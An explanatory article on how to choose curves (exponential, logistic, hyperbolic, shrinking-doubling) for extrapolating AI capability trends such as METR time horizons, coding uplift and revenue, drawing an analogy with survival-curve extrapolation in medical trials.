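# Choosing a curve for extrapolating AI capability trends

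## Why curves that fit the same data can disagree about the future

Extrapolating AI capability trends means fitting a curve to past measurements of what AI systems can do, then extending it to later dates or larger amounts of computing power. Forecasters use this method to estimate when AI systems will be able to do a month of skilled work on their own, how strong the next models will be, and whether progress is slowing. Choosing the curve is hard because very different kinds of curves can fit the same measurements and then diverge within a few years.

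The best-known example comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the time skilled people need for it, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. If that trend continues, the horizon will reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models. A logistic curve is S-shaped, starting like an exponential and levelling off at a ceiling. The fitted curve passed its inflection point, the moment of fastest growth, on 6 June 2025,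 when a logistic curve is at exactly half its ceiling. OpenAI's GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a logistic curve that runs close to GPT-5 must level off below five hours, which is less than a full working day.

Later models have overtaken both. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Drawing on that update, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week, far above a five-hour ceiling, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working month, two doublings away, around the middle of 2027. The new points don't establish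 that the trend is exponential, however, because a logistic curve with a ceiling of 500 hours would also pass close to them.

Well before its inflection, a logistic curve is almost an exact exponential. The percentage by which it falls below that exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10 per cent below. At half the ceiling, it is 50 per cent below, a gap of one doubling, and three doubling times later the exponential is nine times as high as the logistic curve. METR's error bars on a single model have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so the gap between the curves reaches the size of one error bar only when the logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling. One reason METR gives for not fitting a logistic curve at all is that small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust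 any particular fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

### The data and the people who rely on it

Time horizons are one of three kinds of data that forecasters commonly extend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. They point out that a horizon estimate uses only success rates and human completion times, not release dates. The steady exponential on METR's chart is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

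A capabilities index combines scores on many benchmarks, or tests for AI systems, into one number using a statistical model of how hard the tests are. The main example is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Nguyen and Fithian write that because the index is not tied to anything like human working time, it can include many benchmarks, but its numbers are harder to interpret. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering). That score does not translate into hours or jobs, so a forecaster who wants a date from the index has to decide first which score would matter.

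Training loss is a model's average error on its training task, which for a language model is predicting the next fragment of text. Loss falls as developers use more computing power. Fitted relations like this one, between performance and computing power, data or model size, are called scaling laws. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the regularity of scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that have real predictive value. But a scaling law of this kind plots performance against computing power, so a forecaster who wants a date must also extrapolate how fast computing power will grow. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months.

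Investors, officials and campaigners all use the results. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped to set off advocacy for slowing AI development, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to set triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks unaided. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to 2027 after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, which is a wide range to use in forecasting a single year.

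### Noise, parameters and form

A functional form is a family of curves, such as the exponential, the logistic or the power law. Parameters are the numbers that specify one curve in the family. An exponential trend has two parameters, a starting level and a doubling time, and a logistic curve adds a ceiling. The observed range is the span of dates, computing power or task lengths for which measurements exist, and any estimate beyond it is an extrapolation. A crossing date is the date on which a fitted curve reaches a stated threshold, such as 167 hours.

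Reliable data can end before the release date of the newest model. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few long tasks. A METR staff member had already guessed, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and doubted that colleagues could build tasks fast enough to measure them. For a while, new models added little information about the part of the curve that mattered most.

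Noise in the points is the most visible source of uncertainty. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors admitted to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Noise of this size has little effect on the trend because the recorded horizons range from seconds to hours. The slope is almost the same whether GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis. A systematic error in those times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.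 For lack of data, the check did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time itself.

After a forecaster chooses a curve's form, its parameters are still uncertain. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time over the whole record at 196 days, with an interval on its original task suite from 162 to 223. From a horizon of five hours, a working month is about five doublings away, which would take 810 days at the short end of the interval and 1,115 at the long end, a difference of ten months. When METR fitted only models released since 2023, on its enlarged suite, the doubling time was 131 days, which is outside the interval. The interval reflects only how precisely the data determine a constant doubling time, assuming there is one.

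An interval computed within a single form assumes that the form is correct, so it leaves out uncertainty about the form itself. Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which multiplies two logistic curves, one for language models' basic ability and one for their reasoning skill. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They offer it to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not as a rigorous forecast. The same problem arises when growth speeds up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* concludes that several faster-than-linear curves fit any single measure well, so Epoch cannot pin down a precise growth rate.

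The choice of curve can shift a forecast by many years. The METR note discusses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group to which Lifland and colleagues belong, in which the time horizon may grow superexponentially, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. One parameter controls how strongly the doublings shorten, and so how far the curve departs from an exponential. Varying it within the range given in the note moves the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on it. Combining several forms into one larger family therefore turns the uncertainty about form into uncertainty about a parameter that is not identifiable, meaning that the available data cannot determine its value. More data points help only if they fall where the candidate curves have begun to separate.

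### Survival curves, hazards and censoring

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they estimate how long patients will live after a new treatment. They work with the survival curve, which shows the share of a group still alive at each time after the start of follow-up. It starts at 100 per cent and never rises. The hazard is the rate of death at a given moment among those still alive. If 100 patients are alive at the start of a month and two die during it, the hazard is about 2 per cent a month, whatever the size of the original group.

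Trials usually end before most of the patients have died. Analysts freeze the results on a date called the data cut. If a patient joined 14 months before that date and is still alive, the trial shows only that they survived more than 14 months. Statisticians call such a record censored. Analysts cannot drop these patients, because they are disproportionately the long survivors, and cannot count them as deaths at 14 months. Standard methods instead use the fact that the patient was at risk for 14 months and did not die. METR's data has the same problem. When a skilled person gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours, but METR left failed attempts out of its estimates because people often failed for unrelated reasons. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent.

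A health agency deciding whether to pay for a drug compares its cost with the life it adds across all patients, which depends on the average survival time. The median, the time by which half have died, doesn't reflect how long the rest live. Latimer and Adler (2022), in *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*, explain that the average equals the area under the whole survival curve, out to the last death. Much of that area may lie beyond the end of the trial, so analysts fit a curve to the trial data and extend it.

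Suppose a trial stops after two years, with 71 per cent of patients alive after one year and 50 per cent after two. An exponential survival curve, which assumes a constant hazard, passes through both figures, and so does a log-normal curve, whose hazard rises and then falls. The curves never differ by more than about three percentage points over the two years, so a trial with a hundred patients could hardly distinguish them. But at ten years, 3 per cent of patients are alive on the exponential curve and 10 per cent on the log-normal. Average survival is 2.9 years and 4.5 years respectively.

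The standard curves differ in how they let the hazard change over time, and this governs what happens after the data end.

| Survival curve | Hazard over time | Consequence beyond the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | The same proportion of survivors dies every year |
| Weibull | Constant, steadily rising or steadily falling | The direction seen in the trial continues indefinitely |
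| Gompertz | Rises or falls by a fixed percentage per unit of time | A rising hazard ends the curve quickly; a falling one can leave it level above zero, as if some patients never died |
| Log-normal | Rises, then falls | A long tail of survivors |
| Log-logistic | Rises and then falls, or falls throughout | A longer tail still; if the hazard falls throughout, average survival is infinite |

Latimer and Adler add the generalised gamma curve, a flexible form that includes the exponential, Weibull and log-normal as special cases. Diseases don't have to follow any of these shapes. A log-logistic curve may fit two years of data well and still imply an infinite average survival time, which is impossible for human beings.

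### How far the medical comparison goes

The growth rate in AI forecasting is closely analogous to the hazard. A constant hazard gives exponential decline in survival, just as a constant doubling time gives exponential growth in the time horizon. The growth rate keeps rising in a superexponential trend and falls towards zero in a logistic one. In both fields, choosing a curve means making a claim about how a rate will behave after the measurements stop.

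Both fields also work with immature data and several acceptable curves, and in both a wrong choice has serious consequences. Latimer and Adler note that the earlier analysts cut off the data, the more likely their predictions are to diverge. Their example is pembrolizumab, a cancer drug that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraised for cancers of the gullet and upper stomach. NICE's committee found four ways of modelling survival credible. Depending on which one analysts used, the drug's estimated benefit ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 quality-adjusted life years per person (years of life weighted by how healthy they are), and the estimated cost of each such year was twice as high in the least optimistic analysis as in the most optimistic.

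The comparison is weaker in the amount and kind of evidence available. A trial often follows hundreds of patients, and one patient's death ordinarily doesn't affect another's. Ge and colleagues had 15 models, and Nguyen and Fithian had 26. Even those few data points are not independent, because developers build new models on the methods, and sometimes the weights, of earlier ones. Medical analysts can also use older trials and disease registries to see how similar patients fared over many years, but there is no earlier run of AI development to consult. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field also lacks forecasts with known outcomes that it could use to calibrate its methods.

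Forecasts of AI can also affect their own outcome, whereas an analyst's choice of a log-normal curve does not make a patient live longer. Nguyen and Fithian presume that METR's chart has convinced many people that investing in AI will bring returns. Investment pays for the computing power that trains the next models.

The most serious difference is that survival curves have a known end point, while nobody knows where the growth of time horizons ends. Every survival curve must eventually reach zero, and general mortality tables show roughly how long anyone can live. Death is also an unambiguous event, whereas a time horizon is itself a statistical estimate. The METR note finds merit in the argument that an AI system able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, so growth must at some point become superexponential. Ge and colleagues expect the gains from each technique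 to run out, followed by a plateau unless there is a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

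## Choosing the measure and its scale

The measure a forecaster puts on the vertical axis partly determines the shape of the curve. Suppose AI systems gain one unit of ability every year, and each unit quadruples their time horizon. Suppose also that they take a benchmark whose questions have a difficulty of 3 on the same scale, and that their share of right answers follows a standard formula from test theory, 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). Plotted over time, ability is then a straight line, time horizon is an exponential curve, and the benchmark score is an S-curve.

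| Year | Ability index | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 1 minute |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 27% | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 4 | 4 | 73% | 4 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 17 hours |
| 6 | 6 | 95% | 68 hours |

The index grows linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially and the benchmark score follows an S-curve. The score has to flatten because it can't pass 100 per cent, and it rises fastest in year 3 only because the question writers set the difficulty near what models could do that year. A logistic curve would fit the scores perfectly, but its ceiling and inflection point would come from the benchmark's design rather than from AI progress.

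Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the two best-known charts of AI progress differ in this way. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a nearly straight line, which looks like steady improvement, while METR's time horizon curves upwards. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the plain share of tasks solved, so each extra 6 percentage points roughly doubles the horizon.

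Changing the axis does not by itself change a forecast, since a straight line in the index and the matching exponential in hours reach any given level on the same date. Forecasts diverge when people default to the simplest curve on their chosen axis, because a line that is straight on one axis can bend on another. On Lewis's figure, a system that solves 70 per cent of METR's tasks has room for only about five more doublings on those tasks, however much AI improves.

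### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gets from raw test results to its chart in two stages. The first gives each AI system a time horizon. METR groups its tasks into about 80 families of similar ones and assigns each task a length, usually the geometric mean of the times of the skilled people who completed it. For 29 per cent of the tasks METR had no valid human times, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system then attempts the tasks, typically eight times each, and either passes or fails. METR fits a success curve to the results:

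p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task of length t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope, b, controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1, a system succeeds a third of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon, and one time in eleven on tasks ten times as long. The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b), which is a quarter of h when b = 1 and a tenth of h when b = 0.6.

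METR picks the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives each task from a large family less weight. Repeated attempts by one system at one task add less information than their number suggests, because their results are correlated. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, about 60 per cent of these sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83 per cent.

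In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of h against release date for the leading systems and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The logistic curve in the first stage is a function of task length and describes a single AI system on a single date. It doesn't show whether progress will level off. Ge and colleagues claimed that it will, based on a logistic curve fitted over time.

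### Other success curves

In March 2026 Alexander Barry examined for METR how much the horizons depend on these modelling choices. METR had just corrected a mistake in the first stage, a penalty term that made every success curve slightly too shallow. The penalty had lengthened the horizons of strong systems and tended to shorten those of weak ones. Correcting it cut some recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. An error like this changes the slope of the trend line, so it harms a forecast more than an error that moves every point by the same proportion.

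The logistic success curve also fits very short tasks poorly. It predicts almost certain success on them, but AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and those few failures flatten the whole fitted curve. Barry edited the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited record was strictly better than the real one, while the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

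Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One capped the chance of success at 99.5 per cent, even on the easiest tasks, and several dropped the formula and smoothed the raw success rates. Another used the Weibull curve from survival analysis, which treats the chance of passing a task of length t as the chance of going that long without failing, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. If k = 1, the risk of failure is the same in every hour, which is called a constant hazard. If k is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and falls with each hour the system gets through. The 50 per cent horizon is s × (ln 2)^(1/k).

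For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50 per cent horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80 per cent horizons that differed by a factor of 2. Estimates for other systems generally varied less. Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time, close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, where there are few tasks to constrain the curve.

Barry used cross-validation to compare how well each method predicted a system's results on one family of tasks from its results on all the others. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems predicted best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information. The Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions predicted less well, with similar results to one another, so it is unclear from these data which of them describes failure correctly. A shared slope also simplifies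 forecasting, because the 80 per cent horizon is then the same fraction of the 50 per cent horizon for every system, and both have the same doubling time.

Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Removing the public tasks, about 15 per cent of METR's total, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

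The task lengths are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80 per cent of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30 per cent, though Barry can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. Most of these problems affect the newest systems most, and those systems provide the data points that could distinguish an exponential from a superexponential.

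### Hours and difficulty

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. In their models the log-odds of success are α − β × f(log t), where α is the ability of the AI system, β is a shared slope and f is a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. On METR's data, f was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so tasks that take people half an hour are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes.

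Equal multiples of the time horizon therefore don't represent equal gains in ability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases look the same on METR's chart. Systems of the GPT-4 generation could cross the flat stretch, which covers almost four doublings, with little gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted held-out tasks better than METR's shared-slope formula on all twelve of their scores. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new success curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the finding changes the trend's earlier points more than its latest ones.

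When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's ability, α, and rescaled it to minutes, the result matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be better read as a measure of general ability on its tasks than as a literal record of how long a task AI can do. A forecaster can still extend the line, but the label "one month" at the far end is less certain. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight-line relation should continue for tasks longer than the current 30-hour limit. AI systems would cross the range from a week to a month quickly if the relation were flat there and more slowly if it were steep, and checks on METR's formula would not detect either case.

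Lewis proposes that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs for a task multiplies as the task gets harder for them. The exponential would then come from how people work, and any AI system whose ability rises at a constant rate would master tasks that take people exponentially longer. Treating hours as a direct measure of capability gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so that single update would count for more than all earlier progress in AI.

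The case for taking hours at face value is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI system that handles tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. Lewis finds only a loose link between task length and usefulness in practice. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers found that AI's effect on their speed ranged from a 20 per cent loss to a 20 per cent gain.

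### Coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, once called METR's test the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. In August 2026 the group shifted weight from time horizons to two other measures. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. They define this as an AI so valuable for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.

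Time horizons served this purpose badly because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lewis notes that the group extrapolates the 80 per cent horizon to a target somewhere between 3 and 125 years. The ends of that range are more than five doublings apart, or about three years of progress at seven months per doubling. The strength of superexponential growth is also disputed, and it alone could move the date by some two decades.

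Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1, which starts from zero. Its simplest model assumes that this quantity grows exponentially and needs three inputs:

months to target = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

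Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The target matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, would delay the simple forecast by less than four months. The current uplift matters far more, and the evidence on it is poor. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, the Automated Coder is forecast for spring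 2029 if the current uplift is 1.2 and autumn 2027 if it is 4.

The doubling time is based on similar surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but Lifland and colleagues argue that the growth would still be fast unless the overestimate had also been growing.

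A randomised experiment could replace the surveys. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure covers one task and measures the gain over an older AI system, not over working without AI. But repeating the experiment with each new generation of AI would give a growth rate that does not depend on anyone's impressions.

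The group's other new measure is revenue. Lifland and colleagues fit an exponential from the Epoch Capabilities Index to the annualised revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. They estimate that the index is currently rising 15 points a year, so if it keeps rising at that rate, revenue would grow tenfold a year. They expect a slowdown and use growth of five to seven times a year as their median. Revenue is easy to count, but it depends on more than capability, including profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. The revenue at which an Automated Coder would exist is a guess, as is the corresponding time horizon.

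### What METR's November 2026 suite covers

Kinniment and colleagues rebuilt METR's task suite for their November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Success on most of the old tasks was easy to check automatically. Developers can train AI systems on such tasks by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer, and this has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works less well where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

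METR therefore included work that calls for judgement. It had AI systems design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored, and grade philosophical arguments. The staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the systems graded the arguments worse than people did. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to fit a curve, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

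The horizon's recent doubling time of 3.6 months therefore mainly describes work that someone can check quickly. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own evidence of faster progress, which comes mostly from programming and mathematics. The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted index scores into METR horizons at 80 per cent success and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own staff's tasks. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

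A constant 33-fold gap would delay an exponential forecast by about five doublings without changing its slope. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, a forecaster interested in AI research inside companies needs a lower slope as well as a later starting point.

### Tests for a usable measure

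A forecaster needs to know which value of a measure matters. Lewis prefers economic measures for this reason, although they are crude. It is easy to see why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but not why an Epoch index of 300 would. Among measures of AI ability, coding uplift comes closest to meeting this need, because plausible targets for it are only a few months of progress apart.

The measure also needs room above current scores. METR (2026) reported in February that even its expanded suite was nearly saturated. The Epoch index avoids a fixed ceiling by adding harder benchmarks as they appear, but this makes it harder to keep the index's meaning the same across its range. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong systems from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of them test the reasoning skills that new models had just acquired, so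 the change could make steady progress look like an acceleration. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

Time horizons have a similar problem. When METR changed task suites in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 systems it had measured, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals. It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so the earliest part of the record could not be checked on the new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the horizons with a plot of each task's estimated difficulty against the time it takes humans, which would let a forecaster see flat or steep stretches before drawing a line through them.

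## Curves for capability over time

A forecaster has to assume how fast capability will grow after the last measurement. Six curves recur in forecasts of time horizons, each based on a different assumption about the growth rate. In the formulas below, H is the time horizon after t months, H₀ is the horizon at the start and D is the first doubling time.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | Implied future |
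|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H = H₀ × 2^(t/D) | Constant | Each doubling takes D months, indefinitely |
| Quadratic in log horizon | H = H₀ × 2^(t/D + ct²) | Rises by the same amount every month | Ever faster growth, but a finite horizon on every date |
| Shrinking doublings | H = H₀ / (1 − (1 − d)t/D)^q, with q = ln 2 / ln(1/d) | Rises without limit | An infinite horizon after D/(1 − d) months |
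| Hyperbolic | H = A / (t₁ − t)^q | Rises without limit | An infinite horizon at t₁ |
| Logistic | H = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Falls towards zero | A plateau at K |
| Successive S-curves | Sum of several logistic curves | Falls, then recovers with each new technique | Depends on the next technique |

### The reasoning behind each curve

The horizon grows exponentially if developers multiply their inputs, mainly computing power and research labour, by the same factor every year, and if each such increase multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Lifland and colleagues treat exponential growth as a reasonable default for many AI metrics. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds a rule of thumb that such a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. METR's record starts in 2019, so by this rule its trend would probably continue for about seven more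 years.

On a quadratic curve, the growth rate rises steadily, as it would if developers expanded their inputs faster each year. If the horizon's growth rate starts at three doublings a year and rises by one each year, it reaches six doublings a year after three years. The curve keeps bending upwards but doesn't reach infinity at any finite time.

Hyperbolic growth comes from feedback. If better AI speeds up AI research, the horizon's growth rate rises as the horizon gets longer. If that rate is proportional to any positive power of the horizon, the horizon becomes infinite in finite time. If it is proportional only to the logarithm of the horizon, the horizon grows as a double exponential, which eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

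The hyperbolic curve and the curve with shrinking doublings are the same curve in different notation. On a hyperbola, the horizon doubles each time the remaining time until t₁ is multiplied by 2^(−1/q), so each doubling takes d = 2^(−1/q) times as long as the one before. A d of 0.92 corresponds to a q of 8.3, and a d of 0.85 to a q of 4.3.

A logistic curve suits a single technique with limited potential. In a logistic model of METR's time horizon, the relative growth rate falls linearly as the horizon rises toward a ceiling, K. METR's definition doesn't cap the time horizon, so anyone who fits a logistic curve to it is assuming that current methods will reach a limit.

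A sum of S-curves describes a series of techniques, each of which improves quickly, levels off and gives way to a stronger one. If each technique's ceiling is eight times as high as the last one's, and a new technique arrives every 21 months, the total doubles every seven months on average. On a chart this would look much like METR's original exponential. Ge and colleagues multiply their two logistic curves instead of adding them, which assumes that reasoning skill amplifies a model's basic ability rather than replacing it. Either way, past data cover only existing techniques, so a long-range forecast depends on whether another one will arrive. A single jump from one technique can also look like a change in the trend. Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) that METR's faster results that year were consistent with a single jump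 when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3.

### Doublings that shrink by a constant factor

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

T = D + Dd + Dd² + … + Dd^(n−1)

Multiplying T by d moves every term one place along the series, so subtracting dT from T cancels everything except the first term of one series and the last term of the other:

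T(1 − d) = D(1 − d^n), and so T = D(1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

If d is below 1, d^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and T approaches D/(1 − d). Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. If d equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, D, and the curve is an exponential. If d is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the horizon grows without limit but more slowly than any exponential.

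The table gives the months needed when the first doubling takes four months.

| d | 3 doublings | 7 doublings | 17 doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13 | 38 | 162 | Never |
| 1 | 12 | 28 | 68 | Never |
| 0.92 | 11 | 22 | 38 | 50 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 18 | 25 | 27 |

A horizon of about 80 minutes reaches one working month after seven doublings and 85 years of work after ten more. The choice of d hardly matters over three doublings, where the forecasts differ by at most three months, but over 17 doublings the forecast time is nearly three times as long for d = 1 as for d = 0.85.

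With a low d, the choice of target also has almost no effect on the forecast. Raising the target from 85 years to an infinite horizon adds less than two months when d = 0.85, whereas every doubling of the target adds four months when d = 1.

The form of a superexponential curve matters as well as its strength. The quadratic curve described above starts with a four-month doubling time, and its growth rate rises by one doubling per year each year. For the first two years it stays within about 20% of the curve with d = 0.92, a difference far smaller than METR's error bars for a single model. By month 50, the quadratic curve has completed 21 doublings, while the d = 0.92 curve has reached infinity.

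### Hyperbolic fits to METR's data

Soon after METR added GPT-5 to its chart in 2025, a contributor to the forum LessWrong fitted hyperbolic curves to the time horizons. The idea came from physics, where some quantities grow towards infinity as a material approaches a phase transition, usually with an exponent q of around 1. The fitted curves reached infinity in November 2025 for q = 1, in May 2026 for q = 2 and in November 2026 for q = 3, the highest value the contributor thought plausible. Even with q = 1, the squared error was a third of that of an exponential fit.

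Another contributor found that the comparison was unfair. The hyperbolic fit minimised errors in hours and the exponential fit minimised errors in the logarithm of hours, but the two were compared by their errors in hours. The few longest horizons dominate the total error in hours, so the exponential was bound to look worse. When the second contributor fitted both curves in hours, the exponential had an error of 0.107, against 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The hyperbola also did much worse when both fits used logarithms. The first contributor accepted the correction.

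All three dates have now passed, and the longest measured horizon is about a working week. The original fits had already pointed towards an exponential, because their error kept falling as q rose, up to 40. A q of 3 corresponds to a d of 0.79, and a q of 40 to a d of 0.98, which is close to exponential. The results are evidence against steep hyperbolas but don't rule out a d of 0.92.

### The *AI 2027* timelines model

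The best-known forecast with shrinking doubling times is the timelines model that Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were later. The model forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

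The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's 80 per cent time horizon from 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45 per cent weight to exponential growth, 45 per cent to growth in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last (d = 0.9), and 10 per cent to growth slower than exponential. The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research and applied that speed-up to every curve, so even the "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially.

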